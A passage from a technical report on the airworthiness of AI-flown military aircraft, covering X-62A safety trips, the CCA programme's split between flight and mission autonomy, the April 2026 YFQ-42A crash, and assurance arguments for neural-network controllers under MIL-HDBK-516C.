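Gray told The Air Current that all of these flight tests were "low risk", which in flight testing means no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. The rating applied to the whole arrangement, including the safeguards around the unproven neural network. The agent could command only what the interface allowed, and the aircraft would cut it off near a limit. A qualified pilot was ready to take over, and the team tested easier kinds of manoeuvre before harder ones. An AACO official told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the safety trips let the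 team update an agent and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems.

The comparison with normal flying is also less demanding than it sounds. Col. James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, called dogfighting "inherently very dangerous" and cited dozens of midair collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over several decades. A test can match that level of risk and still have a failure rate far above what a certification basis allows.

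The rating transfers poorly to other aircraft. There is only one X-62A, and its trips are set for an airframe whose limits engineers have known for decades, a history that a new uncrewed design would lack. The Air Current notes that the team tightly constrained the conditions in which the AI had control. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* adds that, as of 2025, VISTA testing had not included real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries or missions other than air-to-air.

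Most importantly, the last layer of protection is a pilot. After a trip, the automatic response only has to keep the aircraft flyable until the pilot takes over and decides whether to climb, go home or continue the test. An uncrewed aircraft would need verified software or a ground operator to make those decisions. The proposed Have Leash test also relied on a safety pilot for some dangers that its monitors did not cover.

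In the material released in April 2024, Valpiani said there was no "civil or military pathway to certify machine learning agents for flight critical systems", and gave understandability and verification as the obstacles. This was seven months after the dogfights and about 18 months after the Air Force's advisory on AI in safety-critical functions. Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall still trusted the test arrangement enough to fly in the X-62A under AI control on 2 May 2024.

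### Live sensors and new agents in 2026

In the early dogfights, people locked on to the target and the agent did the flying. In HAVE HEAT, a test programme that finished in April 2026, the X-62A carried an infrared search and track pod, and the agent used the pod's live data to find and intercept a crewed T-38 jet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. The magazine quotes the test wing's spokesman as saying the AI now locked on to targets itself.

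This removes one limitation of the earlier tests but adds a new way to fail. If the software misidentifies the target or misjudges its distance, the agent could fly a smooth intercept towards the wrong place. A trip based on load or airspeed would not react, because the aircraft would be well within its limits. The announcements give no figures for trips, disengagements or rule violations in these flights.

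A parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put an agent from outside the usual prime contractors on the aircraft. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the programme also tested "enhanced safety rules" that stop an autonomous aircraft from violating operational limits set by the user. A safety trip hands the aircraft to the pilot, which interrupts the agent's test even when nothing is seriously wrong. The enhanced rules could act before a trip and keep the test going. Singletary and colleagues limited the load factor in their own flights partly to avoid trips. Kohler does not say how the new rules work or how they performed.

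Both campaigns were part of a larger upgrade. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025) reported in December 2025 that new radar and sensors would let the aircraft fly more complex scenarios and test how AI systems work together. As of August 2026, the Air Force expected to finish installing the radar, RTX's PhantomStrike, and complete ground tests and a few flights by the end of the year, then resume more elaborate testing in early 2027. Demand seems high, as the organisers of a research symposium in August 2026 received more than 30 proposals for the three test scenarios they wanted to pick for fiscal years 2027 and 2028, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026).

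The trips will become more valuable as more developers supply more agents, because nobody can study each agent in depth before it flies. In *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program, expanding boundaries in flight testing of autonomy*, Kohler cites 30 years of demonstrated onboard protection as a reason to use the aircraft for such work. That record covers how the trips protect the airframe and does not automatically extend to the much newer rules about sensors, targets or other aircraft.

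### The XQ-58A and the VENOM F-16s

Two other types of aircraft have flown under similar agents with different protection.

| | X-62A | XQ-58A | VENOM F-16s |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flights | Since December 2022 | July 2023 | Under way by mid-2026 |
| People aboard | Safety pilots | None | Pilot |
| Automatic protection described in public | Over 200 limits, with disengagement and stabilisation | "Multi-layer safety framework", with no details | None |
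| Who takes over from the agent | Safety pilot | Not stated | Pilot, using a switch |

On 25 July 2023, an AI agent from the AACO programme flew an uncrewed jet, the XQ-58A Valkyrie, for three hours over the test ranges at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*, the algorithms had matured through flights on the crewed X-62A, ground tests, trials with the Valkyrie's hardware and millions of hours of simulation.

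Col. Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, said the flight proved out a multi-layer safety framework, but the announcement does not name the layers. They would be more informative for certification than the X-62A's because there was no pilot on board to serve as the last layer. If that layer was an operator on the ground, it depended on a radio link. If it was software, somebody had to show that it could bring the aircraft back or end the flight safely. A single three-hour flight over a test range would have allowed a fairly drastic last resort, such as crashing the aircraft in an empty area, which would be much less acceptable in routine service.

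VENOM fits ordinary F-16s with a kit that lets AI agents control them. The Air Force planned to convert six. DARPA (2026) announced in July 2026 that one was flying under AI control at Eglin, with a pilot aboard who could flip a switch to change between human and AI control. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general and a programme manager at DARPA, said the team had done this without changing the jet's core software.

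Leaving that software unchanged helps with airworthiness because the existing evidence for it should still apply. If the agent's commands pass through the standard flight computer, the F-16's built-in limits on load and angle of attack would apply too. DARPA does not say whether those limits apply, and it mentions nothing like the X-62A's safety trips. The VENOM aircraft may have undisclosed automatic protection, but the publicly described safeguard is an alert pilot with a switch.

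That would be weaker protection in a close dogfight, where waiting even a second for a person to react can be too long. It is more plausible in combat beyond visual range, where the pilots aboard will usually have more time to notice a bad decision. DARPA intends to use these aircraft at that range, and its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme will fly several agents at once in such combat.

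## Separating flight software from mission software on uncrewed fighters

On the X-62A, a pilot takes over when an AI agent fails. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) has no pilot on board, so the US Air Force divides the software into two layers. The flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying within its limits. The mission autonomy, which the Air Force can replace, decides what the aircraft should do and sends requests to the flight autonomy.

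A CCA is an uncrewed fighter that accompanies crewed ones and takes direction from their pilots. Two types are in production, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. Their prototypes are the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A.

### The interface between the layers

In a panel discussion transcribed in AFA's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), Col. Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programmes, said that flight autonomy is "highly coupled with your flight and safety critical software", while mission autonomy contains the tactics. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, whose Experimental Operations Unit is working out how to use the aircraft, called mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat". A learned controller for air combat would be part of mission autonomy.

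The layers communicate through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), which the government owns. Liu and Noble (2026), in *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board*, describe it as a messaging standard that works on any aircraft. An order from a crewed fighter takes this route:

1. The pilot enters the order on a tablet.
2. A data link carries it to the CCA's mission autonomy.
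3. The mission autonomy works out what the aircraft should do and sends a request through the A-GRA.
4. The flight autonomy carries out the request within the aircraft's limits.
5. Status messages return to the mission autonomy and the pilot, who can check that the aircraft is following the order.

The CCA also uses a related standard for mission-level messages, Open Arsenal's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026), which covers commands and information about the situation. The standard leaves the choice of hardware, operating system and transmission method to each programme.

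According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft maker builds the flight autonomy and integrates the mission autonomy into the aircraft. The mission software company only has to make its product comply with the A-GRA, and Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* reports that the company gets a development kit for this. The aircraft maker is therefore best placed to show that another company's software cannot disturb the flight controls.

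### Keeping memory and processor time separate

A messaging standard does not stop two programs on the same computer from interfering with each other. If the mission software overwrote the flight software's memory, or used the processor for so long that the flight software could not run on time, the aircraft could crash even if the mission software never sent a dangerous request.

The simplest protection is to use separate computers. A diagram in a U.S. Air Force (2024) briefing on open architectures shows flight and safety-critical processing apart from the mission computer. If the mission software crashed, its requests would stop but the flight computer would keep running. The flight autonomy would still need a rule for what to do next, such as circling at a safe height or flying home.

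If the layers share a computer, its operating system has to keep them apart. Many civil aircraft use a standard called ARINC 653 for this. Each program has its own region of memory, and the hardware blocks it from writing anywhere else. Each program also has fixed time slots. In a 20-millisecond cycle, for instance, the flight software might get 12 milliseconds and the mission software 8. If the mission software has not finished when its slot ends, the operating system suspends it and the flight software starts on time.

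On a multicore processor, the mission software can still slow the flight software by competing for memory, even though both programs stay in their own slots.

*Air Dominance Architectures* promises "strong isolation" between flight-critical and mission-critical components, but gives no mechanism for separating memory or processor time. Engineers would have to find proof of this isolation in each aircraft's design, and proof for the FQ-42 would not automatically apply to the FQ-44.

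### The case for changing mission software freely

The airworthiness argument for the partition is a form of the simplex argument and has two premises: mission software can affect the aircraft only through requests to the flight autonomy, and the flight autonomy keeps the aircraft safe whatever it receives. If both are true, a new version of the mission software cannot make the aircraft unsafe, and the evidence for the flight autonomy remains valid.

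The Air Force has stated the benefit with varying confidence. The 2025 slides say that the A-GRA "minimizes" the effect of new software on airworthiness, while Liu and Noble describe the effect as "reduced". Liu and Noble claim "no airworthiness impacts" only for a companion standard, the Agile Mission Suite, which covers sensors and mission computers. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, which announced the publication of both standards in July 2026, does not make this distinction. It says that together they allow rapid updates to mission software "without impacting airworthiness".

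The engineers' version is easier to defend because an update to the mission autonomy often changes where the aircraft flies, while an update to a radar program may not.

### Two AI pilots in one sortie

In early February 2026 a YFQ-42A flew with Sidekick, mission software from Collins Aerospace. An operator on the ground sent commands, and the aircraft carried them out for more than four hours, according to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*.

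Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* describes a 24 February flight in which a YFQ-44A took off and flew to a designated point, where Shield AI's Hivemind became active and completed a series of tests. Anduril then switched to its own software, Lattice, which completed the same test points before the aircraft landed.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* says that its work with the two aircraft and two outside suppliers shows that mission software can be separated from a particular aircraft. The flights support this, with some qualifications. Anduril built both the YFQ-44A and Lattice, so the second half of the 24 February flight did not test another company's software. Ben Bradley of Shield AI said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* that the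 Air Force had paired his company with Anduril for flight tests, while Hivemind flew the General Atomics aircraft in simulation. He also said moving Hivemind to a new aircraft takes weeks. The mid-air change was quick because engineers had already integrated both programs.

The published accounts of the flights describe mission software that behaved as expected. They do not cover the most important case for airworthiness, which is mission software that makes dangerous requests. A more informative test would stop the mission software mid-turn, send contradictory commands, or flood the interface with messages, and then measure how the flight autonomy responded.

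### Production and the state of the programme

In June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts for both aircraft and, separately, for mission software. Six companies can compete to supply the software over six years, according to the Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Three (Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) received funding for the first of two six-month competitive phases. The Air Force plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027, but it can buy licences from any of the six. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets operators' needs.

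These contracts reward frequent changes. Jensen's ideal was to tell the supplier after a flight what the crew disliked and receive a corrected version the next morning, though he said this "might be a little ways off". The plan would fail if every version required a full airworthiness review.

The aircraft have taken on harder tasks since then:

- In October, an F-22 pilot gave high-level directions to an FQ-44 in flight, as Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports.
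- In November, Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reported the first formation of several CCAs under Hivemind. They practised air combat beyond visual range.
- On 1 December, DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reported that a YFQ-42A had fired an AIM-120 missile over the Mojave Desert. Anduril's aircraft had done a similar test in July.
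- By 3 December, two aircraft of each type had flown from Nevada to Florida, roughly 1,785 miles, for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters.

A third type, Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A, has also flown (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*). The Air Force wants more than 150 combat-capable CCAs by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) gives an intermediate goal of at least 500 by 2032.

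An aircraft with a production contract still needs separate airworthiness approval. Aerospace America's *Global Panel Addresses Tough Questions as Collaborative AI-Enabled Aircraft Programs Advance* describes full certification of such systems as still some way off, with approval so far covering controlled test environments. Trevithick and Altman expect that the flight to Florida needed special clearances and crewed chase aircraft.

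### The crash of 6 April 2026

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off, near an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) says that a safety review traced the crash to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

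The YFQ-42A's autopilot was a new design. David Alexander, the president of General Atomics' aircraft company, says in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026) that the standard autopilot had flown almost 700,000 sorties and 9.3 million hours. Those flights were on long-endurance drones that do not manoeuvre hard, whereas the YFQ-42A needed "more of a fighter autopilot" that could make violent turns without overloading the aircraft.

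In June, after flights had resumed, Alexander put the new autopilot's record at "like 43 flights", so it had probably flown no more than that before the crash. Even 43 flights without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that failures happen on fewer than about one flight in 14. The millions of hours flown on the standard autopilot are weak evidence of the reliability of a new design for a different kind of flying.

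Trimble calls the new design a non-linear inversion autopilot. An autopilot of this kind contains a model of the aircraft and works backwards from the motion it wants to the control movements that should produce it. Suppose that the aircraft's motion $x$ responds to the controls $u$ as

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u$$

To get the rate of change $\nu$, the autopilot commands

$$u = \hat g(x)^{-1}\big(\nu - \hat f(x)\big)$$

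where the hats mark its own estimates of $f$ and $g$. If the estimates are exact, the aircraft does what the autopilot wants. Both depend on weight and centre of gravity, so an error in either produces the wrong control movement. Feedback from the sensors can correct a small error, but this takes time, and an aircraft that has just taken off has little height to spare.

The same autopilot contains the envelope protections, which limit commands so that the aircraft stays within its abilities. Alexander said that these limits have to change with speed, which "gets really complicated". A wrong weight could therefore upset the controls and the protection together. For example, stall speed, the speed below which the wings can no longer support the aircraft, rises with the square root of weight:

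$$\frac{V_{\text{true}}}{V_{\text{estimated}}} = \sqrt{\frac{W_{\text{true}}}{W_{\text{estimated}}}}$$

If an aircraft weighs 20% more than its autopilot estimates, and the autopilot calculates a stall speed of 130 knots, the true stall speed is about 142 knots. A protection that kept the aircraft just above 137 knots, a 5% margin over the calculated stall speed, would let it stall. These figures are illustrative, as General Atomics has not said how large the error was or how it brought the aircraft down.

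Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* places the autopilot in the flight autonomy, separate from the mission software that Collins and Shield AI were developing. The fault was therefore in the layer meant to protect the aircraft from bad mission software. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the autopilot was a learned controller. The crash is evidence against the premise that flight autonomy keeps the aircraft safe, and would be equally relevant if a human had been sending the requests.

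General Atomics corrected the software, technical authorities endorsed the changes, and the YFQ-42A was flying again by 21 May, after a six-week pause that included the investigation. In February, by contrast, Anduril had switched an aircraft from one company's mission software to another's in flight.

### The defence of taking risk in testing

In Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, Helfrich said that the response to the crash "validates" the programme's "approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", and called it learning by "failing forward".

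The test exposed a serious fault before the Air Force had ordered production aircraft. One uncrewed prototype was lost, and no one was injured. The same fault in service might have grounded every FQ-42. Because the Air Force also had a second type, the YFQ-44A, an exercise with that aircraft went ahead that week.

Helfrich's statement that the team had "pushed the envelope" does not fit the published cause very well. Weight and balance matter on every flight, and the aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, not in an extreme manoeuvre. Ground crews can detect some errors of this kind by comparing the autopilot's figures with those from weighing the aircraft. Whether that would have worked here depends on details that General Atomics has not released.

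The defence also depends on where the aircraft flies. A prototype that fails over the desert endangers few people, but the same failure in formation with a crewed fighter could kill the fighter's pilot. As CCAs join larger exercises, the Air Force can no longer treat the loss of an aircraft as mainly a financial risk.

### Dangerous requests inside every flight limit

The partition argument would be incomplete even if the flight autonomy were perfect. Limits on load, speed and angle of attack prevent the aircraft from breaking up or losing control, but it can still fly into danger while staying within them.

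Suppose a CCA is flying at 250 m/s, 300 metres to the side of a crewed fighter, and the mission software requests a level 2 g turn towards the fighter. The turn is gentle by fighter standards, but it would close the gap in about six seconds. The same turn has a radius of about 3.7 kilometres, so an aircraft heading straight for the edge of a test range would have to start turning at least that far from the edge to stay inside. A request to keep flying straight would not break any flight limit, even at the boundary.

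Fuel has a similar point of no return. If the aircraft is $d$ kilometres from base, burns $b$ kilograms per kilometre and must land with a reserve $F_r$, it can safely fly $\Delta$ kilometres further out only if its fuel $F$ satisfies

$$F \ge b\,(d + 2\Delta) + F_r$$

An aircraft 400 kilometres from base that burns 2 kilograms of fuel per kilometre and keeps 200 kilograms in reserve needs 1,000 kilograms to get home. Chasing a target 50 kilometres further out raises this to 1,200. An aircraft with 1,100 kilograms could make the chase without breaking any flight limit, but it would land with only 100 kilograms, half its reserve, and a strong headwind on the way home could make it run out of fuel before it reached the runway.

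| Danger | A request that could cause it | What a check needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a wingman | A gentle turn towards the wingman | The wingman's position and speed |
| Entering another aircraft's altitude block | A short climb or descent | The current airspace plan |
| Leaving the range | Fly straight on | The aircraft's position and the boundary |
| Running out of fuel | Follow a target further out | Fuel, wind and distance to a usable runway |
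| Hitting a hillside | A shallow descent | The aircraft's position and a terrain map |

Jensen said that everyone in a strike package of 150 aircraft has to trust the autonomous aircraft to keep to their altitude block and not stray into another on the way home.

The mission software can also change the conditions in which the flight autonomy works. Firing an AIM-120, which weighs about 160 kilograms, changes the aircraft's weight and may shift its centre of gravity. The autopilot has to account for both changes immediately, and the YFQ-42A's autopilot miscalculated these two quantities in April. New mission software might also push against the flight limits more often than the old version. As in any simplex system, the protection would then fail more often, even though nobody had changed the flight autonomy.

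### Who checks the requests

In Jensen's account, the mission software does much of the checking. He compared the software to a student pilot who must learn to stay in the assigned airspace and avoid other aircraft before attempting harder tasks. But if the mission software is all that prevents a collision, it performs a safety-critical function. Engineers would have to include it in the thread of components they trace for that function, and a new version could affect airworthiness even if the interface worked perfectly.

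Alternatively, the flight autonomy or a separate verified monitor could check every request. Mission software could then change freely as far as that danger was concerned. This would make the protective layer larger and more complicated, and April's crash was a reminder that this layer can fail too. A check for a range boundary is fairly easy to add, because it needs only a map and a trustworthy position. A check for a wingman is harder, because the wingman's position may come from a radar or data link on the mission side of the partition. The monitor would then depend on equipment outside the protected layer, unless the designers gave it another source.

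A human could also do the checking, which is plausible for fuel because an operator usually has minutes to order the aircraft home. It is much less plausible for a wingman six seconds away, particularly since Jensen says managing other aircraft already puts a high mental burden on the pilot. A data link can also fail.

The Air Force has not publicly settled which component has final authority. Liu and Noble list managing geozones (defined areas of airspace) and handling errors among the A-GRA's high-priority flight-test objectives. They call geozone management a "skill", a word they also use for interchangeable pieces of mission software. This suggests that at least some of this work belongs to the mission layer. Flying's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy* reports that another company, Merlin Labs, is contributing ways for an aircraft to detect faults and recover from failures.

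The US Marine Corps is developing its own uncrewed wingmen, and Trevithick and Altman link to a report in which Marines say that preventing collisions with the crewed aircraft they accompany is still a challenge. An airworthiness authority would need to know which component prevents these collisions before it could agree that the approval remains valid with a new version of the mission software.

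## Building the case for an airworthiness authority

To get approval, a programme has to use its monitors, filters and partitions as evidence that it meets particular criteria in its certification basis. Where a learned controller leaves gaps in that evidence, the programme and the authority have to agree on other evidence, and an official has to accept the remaining risk.

### Tailoring the certification basis

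Adapting the handbook to one aircraft is known as tailoring. The U.S. Air Force's *Certification Basis* (2021), the bulletin with the current rules, treats each part of the certification basis differently:

| Part | What the programme may do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Leave it out, but not reword it | It does not apply to the design |
| Standard | Adjust it, mainly for new aircraft and significant modifications | Safety stays equivalent |
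| Method of compliance | Change the kind of proof | Confidence that the design meets the standard stays the same |
| New criterion | Add one for a technology the handbook does not cover | It has its own standard and method of compliance |

A programme cannot drop criterion 14.3.3, on software's contribution to hazardous events, just because a neural network is hard to evaluate, but it can propose another method of compliance. For example, it could verify the monitor and the recovery controller instead of every command the network might give near the ground. It could also add a criterion requiring the monitor to act early enough for the recovery to succeed even with the longest delay and the largest sensor error.

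The requirement for equal confidence is hard to apply because nobody has measured how much confidence the standard method provides. The Air Force also expects most tailoring to be modest, such as removing options that do not suit the type of aircraft. Replacing direct verification of a controller with an argument about its monitor is a much larger change, and the authority's engineers would have to judge it case by case.

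The bulletin recommends drafting the certification basis before awarding the contract and including it in the request for proposals. This is especially useful for learned software, because a supplier that finds out late which training records the authority wants may be unable to recreate them.

Some programmes cannot reasonably follow the standard process. For these, the U.S. Air Force's *Non-Standard Airworthiness Assessment* (2023) provides a route to flight without a finding of compliance. The Air Force gives experimental programmes and the first fielding of urgent capabilities as examples. Assessors approved by the authority review the available data, one handbook subsection at a time, and identify the hazards of the planned flights. The result is a special flight release, possibly at a higher level of risk. This route could get a learned controller into the air quickly, but it would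 not establish whether the controller meets the handbook's criteria.

### A neural network under MIL-HDBK-516C

Rowanhill and colleagues worked out what an alternative method of compliance might look like for a neural network behind a safety filter. The handbook's usual inference is that a verified controller and a verified vehicle make a safe aircraft. They replaced it with

$$C'_v \wedge R_v \wedge V'_v \;\therefore\; V_p$$

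Here $C'_v$ and $V'_v$ are simpler sets of verified properties for the controller and the vehicle, $R_v$ is the set of verified properties of the run-time assurance, and $V_p$ is again the safety of the aircraft. Suppose the aircraft must stay inside a boundary. Engineers using the old inference would have to show that the network never commands a turn across it. With the new one, they might instead show that the network delivers its commands on time and in the right format, that the filter passes only commands that keep the aircraft inside, and that the aircraft follows those commands closely enough.

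The study applies this to a general design, not a particular aircraft. The design consists of the network, the filter, a component that sets the operating modes of both, and a recorder. Rowanhill and colleagues treat every function except recording as safety-critical, including the network's.

Where the handbook's own method of compliance was practicable, they kept it. They wrote an argument only for the two criteria that they had found impractical to meet with a neural network:

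- **14.3.3, software's contribution to hazards.** The argument satisfies this criterion only in part, because it covers only the hazards that the filter's constraints prevent.
- **15.2.3, the plan for verifying every function.** Rowanhill and colleagues list no limitation here. The control function's main requirement is to keep the aircraft within the safety constraints, which is the filter's job.

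The finding that only two criteria need special treatment is more optimistic than the assessment of Section 15 in the Air Force's 2022 advisory. This may be partly because the study concentrates on what the control function does. A filter does not supply the missing trace from requirements to weights, so a programme might still have to tailor the methods for criteria about how developers build software.

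### From the top claim to 51 pieces of evidence

An assurance argument starts with one claim about the system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Rowanhill and colleagues draw theirs in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that puts claims in rectangles, reasoning in parallelograms and evidence in circles.

Their top claim is that the network and filter together remain safe even when the network gives an unsafe command. Here, "safe" means that each command leaving the filter, if carried out correctly, keeps the aircraft within its safety constraints now and for as long as the combined system stays in control.

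Three lines of support lead to this claim:

1. Simulations and other conventional tests show that the system works in representative and extreme cases. These tests support the claim but cannot prove it.
2. The theory of the filter explains why the claim should hold in cases that nobody tested. Every command passes through the filter, and the filter releases only commands that satisfy the constraints. This requires correct barrier functions, a proof that the filter can satisfy all of them together, and an algorithm that finishes in time.
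3. Ordinary safety engineering shows that faults in the hardware or software will not defeat the design.

Most of the work is in the barrier functions. This is some of the evidence a programme would have to collect for them:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The safety constraint is correct | Written specification, peer review and the authority's sign-off |
| The model of the aircraft is good enough | Analysis, review and a comparison with a more detailed simulation |
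| The model of wind and other disturbances is good enough | Table of limits, review of standards and literature, and expert review |
| The barrier function follows from the constraint and the models | Mathematical derivation, with peer and expert review |
| The filter copes with unusual conditions | Analysis, review of the chosen conditions and plots of the aircraft's response |

The whole argument requires 51 pieces of evidence. The study's breakdown by type adds up to 55, so a few items probably count under more than one type. The largest group is proof and mathematical analysis, with 11 items, followed by analysis of requirements and assumptions and checks on simulation inputs, with eight each. No category is specifically for flight testing, although a real programme would do plenty of it.

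With a list like this, the programme knows what to produce, and the authority can see why it needs, say, a table of wind limits. According to the study, such arguments could eventually shape new editions of the handbook.

### Where the argument is weakest

The argument is strongest in the filter's mathematics and weakest in connecting that mathematics to the real aircraft. That connection depends on people judging that the models are good enough and the constraints are the right ones.

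A more detailed simulation can expose errors in the filter's model, but the two may share some wrong assumptions. In the X-62A's filter flights, an error in the filter's model let the aircraft exceed its g limit. The authority also relies on judgement when it signs off on the constraints. If nobody thought to include fuel, the filter could satisfy every constraint and still let the aircraft fly too far to return.

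The definition of a safe command excludes some failures too. It assumes that the aircraft carries out the command correctly, so a jammed control surface needs a separate argument. It also covers only the time when the combined system is in control, which leaves out the Have Leash hazard of a crew switching the filter on too late.

Even a small doubt about a model can dominate the estimate of risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the filter's model is badly wrong, and that in this case the aircraft crashes once every 1,000 hours. If everything else is perfect, the expected rate is

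$$0.01 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000} \text{ per hour}$$

Flight testing would reduce this figure, but more mathematical proof about the filter would not, because the doubt concerns the model. If the model were badly wrong, the chance of flying 3,000 hours without a crash would be about 5%. A programme that achieved this could reduce its doubt about the model from 1% to about 0.05%, and the expected rate to about one crash in 2 million hours. Demonstrating that rate by flying alone would take about 6 million hours.

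This calculation is the best reason to combine an assurance argument with flight tests, but it depends on the initial 1%, which is a matter of judgment. It also assumes that the tests resemble flying in service. Three thousand hours of gentle flying would give the authority little evidence about a model that fails only in hard turns.

Rowanhill and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not have time to analyse several important parts of the handbook, including Section 4 on systems engineering and Section 6 on flight technology, which contains the criteria for flying qualities and control. They say domain experts and regulators must always check the quality of such an argument. Their design uses an explicit filter, and they say a switching system would need very different arguments. Dillsaver, Clark and Zhang had already shown in a 2017 paper how a switching system could satisfy the handbook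 for a simple adaptive controller.

### Risk with nobody on board

If the design still misses a criterion, engineers estimate the risk. Taking the crew off the aircraft removes one way for people to die, but it has a limited effect on the official risk level. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2020), a mishap is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cause a loss of $10 million or more. Losing an empty aircraft worth that much is therefore in the same category as a death.

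The table below shows how the Air Force's matrix would rate a fault that destroys an uncrewed aircraft once in 100,000 hours. The last two rows use the earlier assumptions that a crash kills someone one time in 1,000 on a remote range and one time in ten over a town.

| Consequence | Rate per flight hour | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of an aircraft worth $10 million or more | 1 in 100,000 | Catastrophic | High |
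| Loss of an aircraft worth $5 million | 1 in 100,000 | Critical | Serious |
| Loss of an aircraft worth $500,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Marginal | Medium |
| Death on the ground, remote range | 1 in 100 million | Catastrophic | Medium |
| Death on the ground, town | 1 in 1 million | Catastrophic | Serious |

When one hazard can lead to several kinds of mishap, the Air Force rates it by the mishap with the highest risk. The most expensive aircraft is a high risk even over an empty desert, purely because of its price. The cheapest is a medium risk over the desert and a serious risk over the town, where the risk to people is higher than the risk of losing the aircraft. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) almost certainly belongs in the first row.

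The assessment has to cover everyone exposed to the hazard, including people not involved in the flight. For a CCA in formation, those exposed include the pilots of the crewed fighters. If one failure in ten led to a fatal collision, the risk of death would be the same as over the town.

The official who accepts the risk also needs to know how many flight hours the acceptance covers. In the Air Force's example, a fault destroys an aircraft once per 100,000 flight hours. A test programme of 100 hours has about a one in 1,000 chance of losing an aircraft to the fault, while a fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year can expect to lose one every year. Both cases are high risk on the matrix, but accepting the risk is much easier to justify for the test programme.

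The unit used to calculate risk can also change its category. The Air Force encourages crewed programmes to calculate risk per sortie, which is stricter when sorties last more than an hour, but allows uncrewed aircraft with long sorties to use flight hours. For example, four catastrophic failures per million flight hours is a serious risk, but with four-hour sorties the same rate is 16 per million sorties, which is a high risk.

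European guidance gives more attention to where and how an uncrewed aircraft will fly. The MAWA Forum's *European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria (EMACC)* (2018), a European counterpart to the US handbook, lets authorities tailor criteria for "expendable" aircraft or those with a short expected life. Authorities should consider whether the aircraft will stay on a controlled range or enter national airspace, and how close it will come to people and property, because these factors may affect whether it can be treated as expendable.

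### What is public about the CCA

The U.S. Air Force says it is tailoring airworthiness for the CCA but has published almost nothing about how. Its 2026 briefing slides, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, list "Tailored Airworthiness" and "Risk tolerant flight test" among the practices that help the programme move quickly. The slides also call the schedule "sacred" and note that the programme continued despite a mishap. They do not identify the criteria, standards or methods of compliance that the Air Force changed.

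Some tailoring would be routine. An aircraft without a cockpit does not need an ejection seat, so the programme can leave out the ejection-seat criteria without reducing safety. Accepting a monitor instead of verifying the mission autonomy directly would be a much more important change. The slides are consistent with either kind of tailoring.

The U.S. Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Airworthiness (AW)* (2020) requires large uncrewed aircraft to follow the standard airworthiness process. There is a simpler route for those that cost less than $1 million and need approval only for flight tests, but the CCA is too expensive for it. A non-standard assessment is still possible because the authority can approve special changes to the process.

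The same bulletin treats the control station as part of the system, wherever the station is located. It also requires engineers to consider delays, errors and dropouts in the data links. If a fighter pilot directs a CCA from a tablet, the assessment may therefore have to include the tablet and the link as well as the CCA.

The prototypes were partly a way to gather this evidence. The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* says their purposes include evaluating airworthiness, flight autonomy and mission system integration. But the Air Force has not published a certification basis for either production aircraft or said which learned functions, if any, it treats as safety-critical.

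### British safety cases

Assurance arguments would be less new in the United Kingdom. Rowanhill and colleagues cite British military aircraft as systems that already use safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under the Military Aviation Authority's rules, it covers the aircraft's design as well as how the service operates and maintains the aircraft. Senior officers known as duty holders are personally accountable for the risk to life.

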